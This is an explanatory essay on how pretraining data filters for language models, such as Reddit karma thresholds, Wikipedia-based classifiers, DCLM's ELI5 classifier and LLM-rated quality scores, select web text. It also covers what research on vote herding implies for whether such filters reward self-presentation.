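# Votes, Links and Quality Classifiers as Filters on Language Model Training Text

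## How training text is chosen and where audiences enter

Language models learn from text, mostly from the public web, and their builders discard most of what they collect before training. An audience-approval filter keeps text because readers voted for it, linked to it or cited it, or because it resembles text they approved. For example, a builder may keep pages that users of the discussion site Reddit voted up, pages that Wikipedia cites, or pages that resemble either kind. People write differently when they want approval, which raises the question of whether these filters tilt a model towards the values people display when they want to be liked.

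A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal settings to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a court ruling, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, describes its own training in these two steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and training stages are all public. Building the base model took more than 90 percent of the computing power, and its pretraining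 mix contained nearly six trillion tokens.

### From the web to the training set

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit behind it in 2007, after leaving Google, so that people without a search engine's resources could study the web. The archive now holds more than 10 petabytes, and a new crawl adds more than two billion pages about once a month. According to a Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Several of the largest companies run their own crawlers and say little about what they keep, so most of the detailed public recipes come from open projects like Olmo.

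Common Crawl's archive contains only a sample of pages from each site it covers. In interviews for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer both rejected the description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The crawler chooses sites by a measure called harmonic centrality. In the standard definition, every other site adds 1/d to a site's score, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to the one being scored. A site that links directly adds 1, and a site two steps away adds a half. The crawler is more likely to include sites with high scores, and it fetches more of their pages. Some very large sites are missing because they block the crawler. Facebook has long done so, and the New York Times now does too.

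*FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline for processing crawled text, describes existing ones as largely alike in their core design. After the crawl, software extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus, advertisements and code. A small classifier then estimates the page's language. In the work behind *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40 percent of Common Crawl documents passed the threshold for English. Simple rules, called heuristics, then remove obviously poor text. One well-known set drops any document that has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, or in which a single repeated line makes up over 30 percent of the text. The next step removes duplicates, both exact copies and pages that differ only in a header or footer. Quality filtering usually comes last because it takes more computation per page than counting words.

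Builders shuffle these steps to suit themselves. The pipeline of *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies first, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and only then applied its blocklist of spam and adult sites. Ettinger and colleagues ran their blocklist at the start. Their counts show how much disappears before anyone asks whether a page is good:

| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Documents left |
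|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklist, heuristics and English check | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Ettinger and colleagues first used a quality score at this point. They sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by score, which made 480 bins, and then decided how often to use each bin. In one example from their paper, the lowest 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. A quality score can therefore determine how often a page is used as well as whether it is included. About 3.15 billion web pages, roughly one in eighty of the starting documents, reached the final mix and supplied 76 percent of its tokens.

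Builders of language models filter training text partly because the raw material is so poor. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) note that the most frequent 13-token sequences in one large collection were strings of repeated characters, with a row of dashes alone appearing 11 million times. Training on such material wastes money. Builders also filter to raise a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, to keep the test questions out of the training data, and to reduce abusive output. They can delete rows of dashes without a theory of good writing, but they need one for the final step, selecting high-quality text. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining text. In common use it means text that humans wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books and journal articles.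 To apply that idea to billions of pages, builders need a measurable stand-in for it, and readers' approval is an obvious candidate.

### Three routes for approval

The simplest way to choose training text is to count votes or links directly. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. This method is appealing because thousands of strangers have already sorted the pages for free. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a later public imitation, calls this "decentralized curation by design". But users voted on the Reddit post, not on the linked page that entered the training set, and they may have read only the headline. The page's author may never have heard of Reddit.

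Votes cover only the pages that someone happened to share. To reach the rest, builders train a quality classifier, a small model that scores a page by its likeness to approved examples or by a rating it has learned to predict. The approved examples form the reference corpus, and the number the classifier gives a page is its quality score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual procedure. The builder takes equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus and from the ordinary crawl, turns each into a list of numbers that captures its wording, and fits a formula that tells the two groups apart. The builder then scores the whole crawl and keeps some top fraction. For an ideal classifier the score of a page x is

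s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the page among the reference texts and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl. A page equally at home in both gets 0.5. One that is four times as probable among the reference texts gets 0.8.

Olmo 3 took this route, with a reference corpus that included answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The two routes can also be combined. If the reference corpus includes pages that Reddit users voted for, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-3, then votes on a few million links help determine which pages are kept from billions that nobody voted on.

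The third route uses a language model instead of readers to judge documents. Albalak and colleagues describe a project that asked GPT-4 to rate documents along several dimensions of perceived quality. Rating every page this way would cost too much, so builders tend to collect ratings for a sample and train a small classifier to predict them. For *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French models, the sample was 500,000 documents machine-labelled as low, medium or high quality. Of the three routes, this one has the weakest connection to what readers liked. Whether it counts as audience approval is open to dispute, because no audience rates the documents, but models like GPT-4 have been post-trained on human ratings, which presumably influence their judgments of quality.

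### Seen, liked, judged good, true

Discussions of these filters often conflate four properties of a text: whether many people see it or link to it, whether people like it, whether an editor, examiner or classifier rates it as good by some standard, and whether it is true.

Harmonic centrality roughly measures a site's visibility. A site gains from every link, including links from people who want to warn others about it. Karma comes closer to measuring approval, though voters' motives are unclear. Radford and colleagues took three points of karma as a sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Karma also depends on who votes. Baack objects to upvotes as a measure of quality on the ground that Reddit's users are a fairly homogeneous group and include many members of toxic communities, whose votes count like anyone else's.

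Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a quality classifier gives higher scores to articles from factually reliable news outlets. They rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, though samples that large should have revealed any gap of practical size. A high score from this classifier is therefore poor evidence that a text came from a trustworthy source. The ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet can print accurate stories, so the comparison does not establish whether the classifier scores accurate articles higher than false ones.

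These distinctions limit what each kind of evidence can show. A study of posts that spread widely provides evidence about visibility and perhaps about liking, but little about a classifier whose reference corpus is an encyclopaedia.

### A chain of four links

Self-presentation is the way people shape what they say about themselves for their readers. Most people do it constantly and without much deceit, by telling stories in which they behaved well and leaving out those in which they didn't. The hypothesis that audience-approval filters carry this habit into language models depends on four conditions.

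1. **Audiences reward certain kinds of self-presentation.** Posts that show their authors in some particular light, as kind, say, or modest, or wronged, must collect more votes, links or citations than comparable posts that do not. It is not enough that popular posts share some feature. Research that Gururangan and colleagues cite associates viral material with awe, anger and anxiety, and an angry post need not flatter the person who wrote it.

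2. **The filters select text that carries them.** The right comparison is with the text that the filters discard. Nearly everything on the public web was written for some reader, so a training set full of polished selves would prove nothing by itself, as the unfiltered crawl might be just as full of them. The readers in question are human ones. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many people whose writing ends up in these collections have no idea that it did.

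3. **Training on that text changes the values a model expresses.** Values here means the priorities that show in a model's answers and choices. One possible change is a stronger social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others instead of accurate ones. A model might also learn to imitate self-flattering writers when a prompt calls for one and otherwise stay as it was.

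4. **The change survives post-training.** This stage exists to alter how a model behaves, and it could easily overwrite a slight tilt from pretraining. There is some reason to think that it need not. Anthropic trained Claude on machine-written documents about the principles the company sets for it, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, all in the style of ordinary pretraining text. The model's behaviour moved closer to what the company intended, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. But Anthropic chose those documents for their moral content. A filter that keeps web pages with three upvotes gives a much fainter push, if it pushes in any consistent direction.

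The whole chain fails if any one step fails, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each step is plausible. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance. A step can also hold so weakly that the final effect is too small to measure.

The effect could even be the opposite, because filters may remove personal writing altogether. In student opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues found that first- or second-person pronouns were associated with a quality score about 5 percentage points lower, after controlling for topic and length. Some personal writing is lost before any classifier runs, since Common Crawl can't reach most of what people tell their friends on Facebook. Privacy rules remove more. When Ettinger and colleagues screened academic PDFs for personal information, they asked whether each type of document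 was meant for the public. That test keeps a conference paper with its authors' names and employers but removes a bank statement with the same details. The remaining training text would contain less writing in which people talk about themselves, whether candidly or flatteringly, and more in which the author hardly appears.

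## How the filters work, from the builders' own papers

Two filters based on readers' approval can keep very different text, depending on who voted, what they voted on, and how strictly the builder applies the score. Builders have published most of these details for the best-known filters, in one case down to the line of code. Between 2019 and 2026, they moved from counting votes to training classifiers on text that had won votes, and then to using language models to rate text.

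### Three points on Reddit

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, to get text that was both varied and intelligible. Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels, and Radford and colleagues wanted examples of as many subjects and tasks as possible. Common Crawl offered that variety, but in their first experiments they found, as another team had, that many of its documents were mostly unintelligible. The other team had kept only the documents most similar to the test it wanted its model to pass. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had chosen instead, because they did not want to guess in advance what their model would be for. Sorting a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much, so they used Reddit's votes.

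"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, describes a training set built from Reddit links. The researchers collected every outbound link that had received at least 3 karma, 45 million in all, and extracted the text of the linked pages. The version they used for GPT-2 leaves out links created after December 2017. After removing duplicates and applying some cleaning rules, they had slightly more than 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes, or about 5,000 characters per document. They also removed every Wikipedia page because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia, including some used as tests, and overlap between training text and test questions would have made the results harder to interpret.

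Three karma is a low threshold. Reddit ordinarily counts the submitter's own vote, so a new post starts at 1 and needs only two more upvotes than downvotes from other users. A page whose link got 3 points entered WebText on the same terms as one whose link got 30,000. The rule therefore removes links that got little support from other users, which presumably include a great deal of spam, but does little to favour the most popular ones. If competition for votes changes how people write, WebText gives no extra weight to the pages whose links got the most votes.

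Collecting only outbound links also left out most of the writing that competed directly for votes. The text came from the linked sites, not from the posts and comments that Reddit's users wrote for one another with the scores in plain view. A journalist may well write a headline with sharing in mind, but the karma went to whoever posted the link, so votes rewarded the article's wording only indirectly. For the hypothesis about self-presentation, this is a weak form of selection.

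OpenAI released neither WebText nor the code that produced it. According to OpenWebText2's background notes, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt WebText from the published description and wrote their own version of the missing cleaning rules. They removed near-duplicates, dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens, and ended with 8,013,769 documents, very close to OpenAI's figure.

OpenWebText2 then extended the method to all Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020. Its rule differs slightly from the original in requiring a "minimum combined reddit score" of 3. The documentation does not define "combined", but presumably a page posted several times gets the sum of its posts' scores. If so, a page could get in with three posts of one point each, even if the only votes came from the people who posted it. The score rule and the removal of near-duplicates reduced the collection from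 69.5 million documents to 17.1 million.

### From votes to a classifier

GPT-3 needed far more text than upvoted links could supply. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's 2016 to 2019 releases and kept 570 gigabytes. They trained a quality classifier to choose the pages, using WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books found on the web as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative ones. The negative examples therefore included good pages as well as bad.

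The classifier itself is very simple. Software splits a page into words and assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots, so that the page becomes a list of counts. (Two different words can land in the same slot, which costs a little accuracy and saves a lot of memory.) Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then gives each slot a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

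s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the counts, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b a constant. Training adjusts the weights until curated pages tend to score near 1 and crawl pages near 0. A page that uses the vocabulary of WebText, Wikipedia and books gets a high score regardless of its claims, and shuffling its words would not change the score.

Brown and colleagues did not simply keep everything above a threshold. For each page they drew a random number and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − s. They drew from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and now and then a large one, and set its parameter α to 9. The function in their code, from the NumPy software library, uses a version of the distribution that starts at zero. With that version, the chance that a draw exceeds some value t is (1 + t)^−α. Replacing t with 1 − s gives the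 chance of keeping a page:

P(keep) = (1 + (1 − s))^−9 = (2 − s)^−9

The chance falls steeply as the score drops. The middle column of the table below shows the likelihood ratio for each score, assuming an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and crawl pages.

| Score | Probability among reference texts, relative to the crawl | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 times as high | 42% |
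| 0.8 | 4 times as high | 19% |
| 0.5 | equal | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | one ninth | 0.3% |

A page needs a score of about 0.92 to have an even chance of being kept. One that scores 0.9 is about 137 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.1. Low scorers still have some chance because Brown and colleagues wanted the collection to include some documents unlike the reference texts. How many get through depends on how common they are. From a batch of 1,000 pages that score 0.1 and 10 that score 0.9, the rule keeps about three of the first kind and four of the second. High scorers go from 1 percent of the batch to more than half of what remains, and low scorers make up the rest.

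WebText, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had voted for, supplied the classifier's positive examples. It also determined how strict the filter was, because Brown and colleagues chose α to match the scores that their classifier gave to WebText documents. An enlarged version of WebText, made by collecting links over a longer period, went directly into the training mix. It held 19 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of the 499 billion available, but supplied 22 percent of the training examples. Training went through it 2.9 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered crawl, which supplied another 60 percent of the examples. So about four fifths of GPT-3's training examples came either from pages that Reddit users had voted for or from pages that a classifier had chosen partly for their likeness to such pages. In their acknowledgements, Brown and colleagues thank the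 people who were "involved in indexing or upvoting the content".

The classifier captured little of what a vote meant. A user may have voted for a page because it was funny or because it exposed a fraud, but the classifier could learn only from the words that voted pages shared with one another and with Wikipedia and books.

### Wikipedia as the standard

A second family of filters uses Wikipedia as the model of good text. The best-known public example is the classifier from RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate the data behind Meta's LLaMA models. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes that classifier as identifying documents similar to "Wikipedia articles or references". The references are the outside pages that Wikipedia cites.

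A classifier that learns from the pages Wikipedia cites can learn from a wider range of writing than one that learns from Wikipedia's own articles. The articles are impersonal, and many people may have worked on each one. A cited page can be nearly anything, for example a newspaper report, a table of government statistics or a musician's own website. Editors cite a page because they consider it usable evidence for a statement, which has little to do with whether they like it. They may cite a boastful personal page because it contains a date of birth.

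RedPajama's second version contains 30 trillion tokens of unfiltered crawled text, with quality measurements attached to the documents. A team that downloads it can use those measurements to set its own cutoffs, or ignore them. Two models trained on "RedPajama" may therefore have learned from quite different selections of text.

Before its classifier runs, RedPajama processes crawled text with an earlier pipeline, CCNet, which makes a useful contrast because it compares pages with Wikipedia without using a classifier. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each paragraph of a web page. The measure is perplexity. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

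PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 100, the text's perplexity would be 100. Wenzek and colleagues used a model that predicts each token from only the four before it, because such a model is fast. A low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia phrase by phrase.

A classifier compares two collections of text, while perplexity depends on only one. A page of stock phrases could get a good perplexity because Wikipedia also contains those phrases, yet score poorly with a classifier because they are even more common on the rest of the web. Perplexity is also more practical outside English. Wenzek and colleagues point out that rules such as keeping links shared on Reddit suit only English. They trained Wikipedia models for 48 languages and split each language's pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. They set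 the boundaries separately for each language, partly because the Wikipedias differ so much in size. The English model was trained on 534 megabytes of text and the Gujarati model on 12.

They then removed no text based on its score. They thought perplexity was a fairly good guide to quality, since journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. But they also found valid text in the tail, including conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, and thought some of it might be useful. Training only on the head discards that text. Blog commenters also write for an audience, so a strict Wikipedia standard can remove much of the writing in which they present themselves to others.

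### Explanations that won a vote

The recipe that applies human votes most directly to the text comes from *DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which set up a competition for training data. The team extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the way each model trains, so any difference in the results must come from the choice of text. Their own entry relies on a quality classifier trained on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples.

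Half of the positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The other half come from r/ExplainLikeImFive, or ELI5, the Reddit forum for simple explanations. For each question, Li and colleagues joined the post to the answer with the highest karma and applied these rules:

- The question must have a score of at least 0.
- The best answer must have a score of at least 5.
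- The question must have at least three comments.
- If two answers tie for the highest score, the longer one wins.

For example, a question with 0 points passes if its three answers scored 5, 5 and 2, and the longer of the two top answers becomes an example of good text. The standard is low for the question, which readers may have been indifferent to, but higher for the answer, which must have attracted several votes and scored at least as high as the other answers.

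On ELI5, unlike in WebText, people voted on the answer itself, the answer became the training example, and its author received the karma. This matters for self-presentation because people who answer on ELI5 know that strangers will judge what they write within hours. If people write differently when they want approval, these answers should show it, though the genre limits how. An explanation of why the sky is blue leaves little room for its author's life or virtues, but more for sounding friendly, patient and sure of the facts.

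Li and colleagues chose ELI5 because they wanted good question-and-answer text on many topics, not because they trusted Reddit's judgment. They used the vote rules to weed out poor answers. They also tried the older standards in the same classifier: Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, and a GPT-3-style mixture of both with books. They kept the combination of OpenHermes and ELI5 because models trained on the text it selected did best on their main set of tests.

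The negative examples were crawled pages that had already passed heuristic rules and had duplicates removed, so the classifier learns to tell its positive examples from fairly clean web text, not from obvious junk. It uses fastText, which learns a short list of numbers for each word, averages the lists over the page and converts the average into a probability. Li and colleagues also gave it pairs of neighbouring words, so it can take some account of word order, but only across two words.

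A classifier this simple will use any clue that separates the two sets, relevant or not. When Li and colleagues tested Wikipedia as the positive set, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90 percent of articles and the classifier could have relied on them. They took the negative examples from an extraction program that strips menus and other boilerplate more thoroughly, and suspected this helped for a similar reason.

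Li and colleagues score every page and keep the top 10 percent. Unlike in the random draw for GPT-3, a page just below the cutoff has no chance of being kept. The cutoff also depends on the batch. Of the imagined 1,010 pages above, the rule keeps 101, including all 10 of the high scorers and 91 of the low ones. If the batch contained mostly excellent pages, the rule would still discard most of them. Li and colleagues also tried keeping 15 and 20 percent, but chose 10. They raised the cutoff further in the last phase of training their largest model, so the pages most like ELI5 and OpenHermes were concentrated at the end.

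The finished dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the original pool. Li and colleagues left out all Common Crawl releases from 2023 onwards to keep large amounts of text generated by language models from "polluting" the collection. Yet half of the examples they used to recognise good human writing were synthetic. A high score can mean that a page resembles a popular Reddit explanation or a chatbot's answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

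Li and colleagues also tested links as a sign of approval. PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. The researchers sorted pages into five bands by the PageRank of the sites that hosted them. No band made better training text than a random sample from all five, and they dropped the idea. Links still influence which pages Common Crawl collects, but the DCLM filter does not use them.

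### A language model in the reader's place

FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, uses a language model instead of human readers to judge pages. The model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scores the rest. The original FineWeb dataset contains 15 trillion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, the strict version of FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of them (about 9 percent), and a looser version keeps 5.4 trillion (about 36 percent).

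A Reddit user can vote for a page for any reason or none, whereas the language model uses criteria given in its instructions, which don't include charm. By this standard, a dull page on photosynthesis may score higher than a vivid personal essay that thousands of people would share. If self-flattering writing survives such a filter, it is presumably because it also teaches something.

The method needs only a language model that can read the target language, not a suitable forum or a large encyclopaedia, and builders of smaller models have copied it widely. For the Arabic model in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B scored 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational level. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose builders used a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral as the rater. They then fitted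 a linear regression that predicts the rating from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They call the result FineWebEdu German.

*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes the difficulties of filtering training text for a Turkish model. Heuristic rules let through grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling pages, advertising and articles written to attract search engines. No ready-made Turkish classifier existed, so the builders had a language model rate about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A fastText classifier trained on those ratings reached only 54 percent accuracy. A larger Turkish model gave the exact rating 71 percent of the time and came within one point 94 percent of the time, but it could process fewer than 100 documents a second, far too slow for a web crawl.

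They solved this by training a new fastText classifier on the larger classifier's outputs for about 480,000 documents, reduced to keep or discard. The new classifier matched the larger one on 94.4 percent of unseen documents and ran about 90 times as fast. The 94.4 percent measures agreement with the larger classifier, which itself imperfectly reproduced the language model's ratings. The final decision on a page is therefore two approximations removed from those ratings, and no human reader takes part.

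To train a quality classifier for their dataset GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM used a large Mistral model to rate 600,000 FineWeb documents from 1 to 5 for educational quality. The classifier's 200,000 positive examples included only 10,000 of the documents rated 4 or higher. The other 190,000, or 95 percent, came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by another Mistral model. The negative examples were 200,000 documents rated 2 or below.

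### What builders use now

In published recipes of 2025 and 2026, Reddit votes still affect training data mainly through the DCLM classifier and its descendants. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the DCLM classifier the prevailing quality filter and criticise it for discarding too many pages about code. Li and colleagues report that later projects building on their benchmark or methods include OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from Nvidia. Developers also reuse filtered datasets directly. Zyda-2, a collection of 5 trillion tokens, combines DCLM's finished dataset with FineWeb-Edu and others.

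GneissWeb uses the DCLM classifier unchanged, alongside the IBM classifier trained mostly on synthetic text. It also uses a readability formula that adds the number of words in a text to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides the sum by the number of sentences. A lower score means the text is easier to read for people who learned English as a foreign language. Emami Gohari and colleagues set the score limits by subject because texts on science and medicine are naturally harder to read.

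GneissWeb's builders also filter much less severely, keeping roughly two thirds of FineWeb. They wanted about 10 trillion tokens for the long first stage of training, and thought that filters that remove some 90 percent of the text would leave too little. The same classifier with the same ELI5 examples can thus remove only the pages least like the reference corpus or keep only those most like it, depending on how much text the builder keeps. Evidence about strict filtering may not apply to lenient filtering.

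For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. WildChat contains messages from real users, but nobody voted on them. ELI5 is the only one of the four sources chosen for its audience's votes, and the other three show conversations with an AI assistant. If this classifier favours a particular style, it could as easily be that of a helpful assistant as that of a popular Reddit user.

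Olmo 3 also shows how builders combine methods. Ettinger and colleagues applied the DCLM-style score to general web pages. For computer code, they used a collection that its makers had filtered for educational programming content, and for mathematics, they used web pages that had scored at least 3 on a separate quality classifier. Wikipedia, once a standard for judging other text, and its sister site Wikibooks together supply only 0.04 percent of the tokens in their mix. Wikipedia alone supplied 3 percent of GPT-3's mix.

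The company Reflection, which trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, tested the standard classifiers and rejected them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers with the company's own idea of quality. The first test used a small set of documents, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, that the team had picked by hand to expose particular failures. It measured the chance that a classifier ranks a good document above a bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52. In a second test, a language model ranked about 100 documents from best to worst. DCLM's scores had almost no correlation with that ranking (0.02), and FineWeb-Edu's had a modest one (0.37).

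Reflection then built a replacement. The team prompted a strong language model to act as judge and checked that its judgments agreed well with the hand-picked labels. The judge labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained a small classifier on those labels. This classifier scored 0.91 on the first test and 0.88 on the second. These scores are less impressive than they look, because Reflection chose the documents, wrote the judge's instructions and also used a language model for the ranking. A classifier trained on one company's idea of quality should match that idea better than outside classifiers do. The team noted that agreement with human judgments does not guarantee better training text, so it also compared the classifiers by training models on the text they selected.

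Still, three classifiers that are all meant to measure quality can rank the same pages in nearly unrelated orders. So a tilt in DCLM's selection, whether towards friendly explanation or anything else, can't be assumed for Beam or for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, and each filter has to be examined separately.

Beam's recipe also contains a small popularity rule. When the same code file appears in several GitHub projects, Reflection keeps the copy from the project with the most stars (roughly GitHub's version of likes) and forks (copies made for further work). This changes almost nothing, because the files are identical and the rule only determines which one is called the original.

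General web writing has also become a smaller part of some models' training. English web pages supply 35 percent of Beam's training tokens, code another 35 percent, and scientific and technical text 24 percent. Reflection selects the web pages by keeping the best-scoring 45 percent of the tokens in a larger pool, and it repeats the best pages up to about twice. People rarely present themselves to an audience in code, so any effect the web filter has on self-presentation is limited to a minority of Beam's training text. The same filter would matter more for Olmo 3, which gets about three quarters of its tokens from web pages.

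All of this comes from builders who publish their methods, and many do not. Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that the makers of the openly downloadable Llama, Mistral and Gemma models described their training data only coarsely, if at all. Emami Gohari and colleagues made the same complaint about Llama 3 and Mixtral a year later. Even Reflection, which explains its procedure at length, does not identify the model used as a judge or the design of the small classifier trained on that model's judgments.

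OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 are unusual because they describe a leading commercial laboratory's filter in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. Researchers have relied on those descriptions ever since. But the papers describe models from 2019 and 2020, and they do not establish that OpenAI still uses Reddit votes to select text. The open recipes of 2025 and 2026 also do not show what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI do now.

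## What votes and likes reward

The first step in the chain holds only if readers reward writers for presenting themselves in a particular way. Scores are an imperfect test of this because they also depend on luck, timing and earlier votes.

### An arbitrary first vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the effect of earlier votes on a news site where users vote on one another's comments. UPI (2013) described the site as similar to Digg and Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. The three groups should therefore have been equally good on average, and any later difference between them must come from the extra vote.

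On the site studied, an extra upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, which would raise the number of upvoters from 50 in 1,000 readers to 66. The effect accumulated, and comments given the extra upvote finished with scores 25 percent higher than those left alone. An extra downvote had no lasting effect. Some readers followed it, but others voted the comment back up, and Taylor (2013) explains in a *Science* paper on social influence bias that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

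The extra vote worked at least partly by changing opinions. People judged a comment more kindly after seeing that somebody else had liked it. The researchers followed the same users over many votes to check whether the extra vote had attracted different voters, such as people who like to vote things up. They found little sign of that, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of users. Taylor concludes that a high rating does not necessarily mean high quality.

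At WebText's threshold of 3 karma, an arbitrary vote matters mostly because it is a large part of the score a link needs. Suppose that ten people see a new link, that each has a 10 percent chance of voting it up, and that nobody votes it down. The link starts at 1 point and needs two more, which it gets about 26 percent of the time. If a friend of the submitter votes it up first, it needs only one more, and its chance rises to 65 percent. Herding adds less, since even if the friend's vote made all ten readers 32 percent more likely to vote for the link, its chance would rise only to 76 percent. Two equally good pages can therefore have very different chances of entering the training set.

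Reddit has a partial remedy for herding. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, by Tausczik and Cupani, explains that since 2013 a community's moderators have been able to hide the scores of comments for a fixed period, so early voters judge a comment without seeing its score. But votes also affect which posts people see. The site's "Hot" ranking combines a post's age with the logarithm of its score. Going from 1 point to 10 therefore lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100, which gives the first few voters far more influence over the post's future than the hundreds who may come later.

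### Good links that readers missed

Those first few voters don't always turn up. A 2013 study by the researcher Eric Gilbert found that users had overlooked 52 percent of Reddit's most popular links the first time somebody submitted them. Gilbert's explanation was that voting takes a little effort and benefits everyone else, so too many users leave it to others. Nieman Lab's report on the study mentions other possible reasons, such as the time of day, the submitter's knowledge of Reddit's communities (subreddits), and a better-worded title on the second attempt. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that the site exists for its readers and not for the people who submit links, so a link that catches on at the third attempt is not necessarily a failure.

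Martin's defence also holds fairly well for WebText, because a page needed only one successful post and people could keep sharing it until one succeeded. But Gilbert's sample included only links that eventually became popular, so it can't be used to estimate how many equally good pages were posted once, ignored and never posted again.

Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, collected every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that roughly 52 percent had a score of 1 or less. The match with Gilbert's figure is a coincidence, since Gilbert counted only popular links. A threshold of 3 would have excluded more than half of that month's posts, many of which were probably unread rather than disliked.

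How hard it is to get 3 points also depends on where somebody posts. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, collected Reddit posts from 2018 to 2022 that shared YouTube videos. These are some of the subreddits with the most such posts:

| Subreddit | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| r/videos | 305.9 | 1 |
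| r/leagueoflegends (a video game) | 217.2 | 2 |
| r/kpop (Korean pop music) | 108.5 | 52 |
| r/SquaredCircle (wrestling) | 82.0 | 17 |
| r/Music | 63.9 | 2 |
| r/listentothis (music) | 37.8 | 3 |
| r/SmallYoutubers | 1.2 | 1 |

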